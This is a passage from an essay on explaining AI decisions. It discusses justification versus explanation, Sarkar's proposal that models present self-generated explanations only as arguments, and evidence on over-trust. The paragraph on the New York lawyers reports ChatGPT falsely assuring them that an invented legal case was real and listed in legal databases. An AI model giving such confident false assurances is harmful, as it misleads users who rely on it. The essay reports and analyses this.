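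Babic and colleagues partly anticipate the problem, because they want people to examine outcomes and procedures across many decisions. In one of their cases, a queue has 50 older white patients in poor health, followed by 50 young Black patients in good health, including Tom in position 57. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place. They consider the defence that the positions were random, which might make even an unequal result fair. But a random order has only about a 1 in 10²⁹ chance of putting all 50 white patients first, so the queue would be overwhelming evidence against that defence.

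Other patterns are harder to judge. In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. The policy may still be sound if the white patients really are sicker, but it is much harder to defend if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Researchers could investigate this by following up the patients it refused, again without an explanation of the model.

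So the proposal works better for reviewing a whole system than for answering one person. Babic and colleagues nevertheless say that what matters to people affected by automated decisions is a right to a justification, not to an explanation. A justification would not have satisfied any of the 100 refused patients who suspected that race had decided the matter. The law on refused loans also requires more than a justification, because lenders must give the reasons they actually used.

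### Arguments for readers to test

Language models readily produce arguments for their answers, and Sarkar wants developers to present these arguments only as arguments. He points out that a model asked to explain an answer generates more text in the same way as it generated the answer. He calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to explain. Under his proposal, a system asked for an explanation would first state that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer that the user could judge on their merits.

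Sarkar may be too pessimistic about self-explanations, which did help predictors in Mayne and colleagues' tests. His proposal is useful either way, because a good argument doesn't depend on the model's self-knowledge. In his example of a system that writes spreadsheet formulas, users mostly need to know what a formula does, not how the model produced it, and they can check an explanation by trying the formula on a few rows. Sarkar also favours citations that users can follow and separate tools for checking a model's output.

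People do not always check when they can. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who gave a court a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. The lawyers relied on this assurance, although it was a claim about the world that a search of either database would have shown to be false.

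Experiments suggest that the lawyers were not unusual. Sarkar cites research in which people trusted meaningless explanations, and a study that found data scientists could trust interpretability tools too much. He also cites Fok and Weld, who conclude that explanations rarely help people and AI together do better than either alone.

Explanations may be much more useful for catching an AI's mistakes when people can easily check them. In Senoner and colleagues' experiments, factory workers had a picture of a faultless circuit board to compare against, and heat maps made them more likely to overrule the AI's mistakes. Radiologists had no such picture, and heat maps made them less likely to overrule mistakes. The two groups also differed in other ways, and people may treat written arguments differently from heat maps.

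Sarkar did not test his disclaimer. He cites evidence that guiding questions improve reading comprehension, and that people reason better when an AI presents its explanations as questions. These results make the idea plausible, but users would still need the time and knowledge to assess the arguments. Even experts may lack the time. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, told The Verge that it was overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40-page list of summaries of OpenAI's manuscripts.

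### Finding hidden bias and predicting failure

Explanations of answers are a poor way to find hidden bias, because a biased model can give answers that are justified by good reasons. The invented bank with the district rule could refuse a northern applicant whose income was too low for the loan. An accountant could confirm that the refusal was sensible, but would have to intervene on the model to discover that the address had decided it.

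A justification can also be correct without helping anyone predict when the model will fail. Suppose one of DeGrave's networks correctly diagnosed a patient, and a language model added a report describing a cloudy patch in the left lung. A radiologist could confirm both the patch and the diagnosis from the X-ray, but she would have no warning that the network relied partly on the laterality markers and would do much worse at another hospital. The heat maps and the results of swapping the markers did give that warning, because they were evidence about the network.

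A Lean proof doesn't help people predict whether the model will solve the next problem. They need the model's record for that, including its failures. Willison (2026) complained in August that OpenAI had published ten earlier proofs without saying how many problems it had tried unsuccessfully. The October figures suggest that the model produced a result for roughly one problem in 11. A mathematician can use that rate to decide whether a new attempt is worthwhile, but not whether to believe an unchecked proof.
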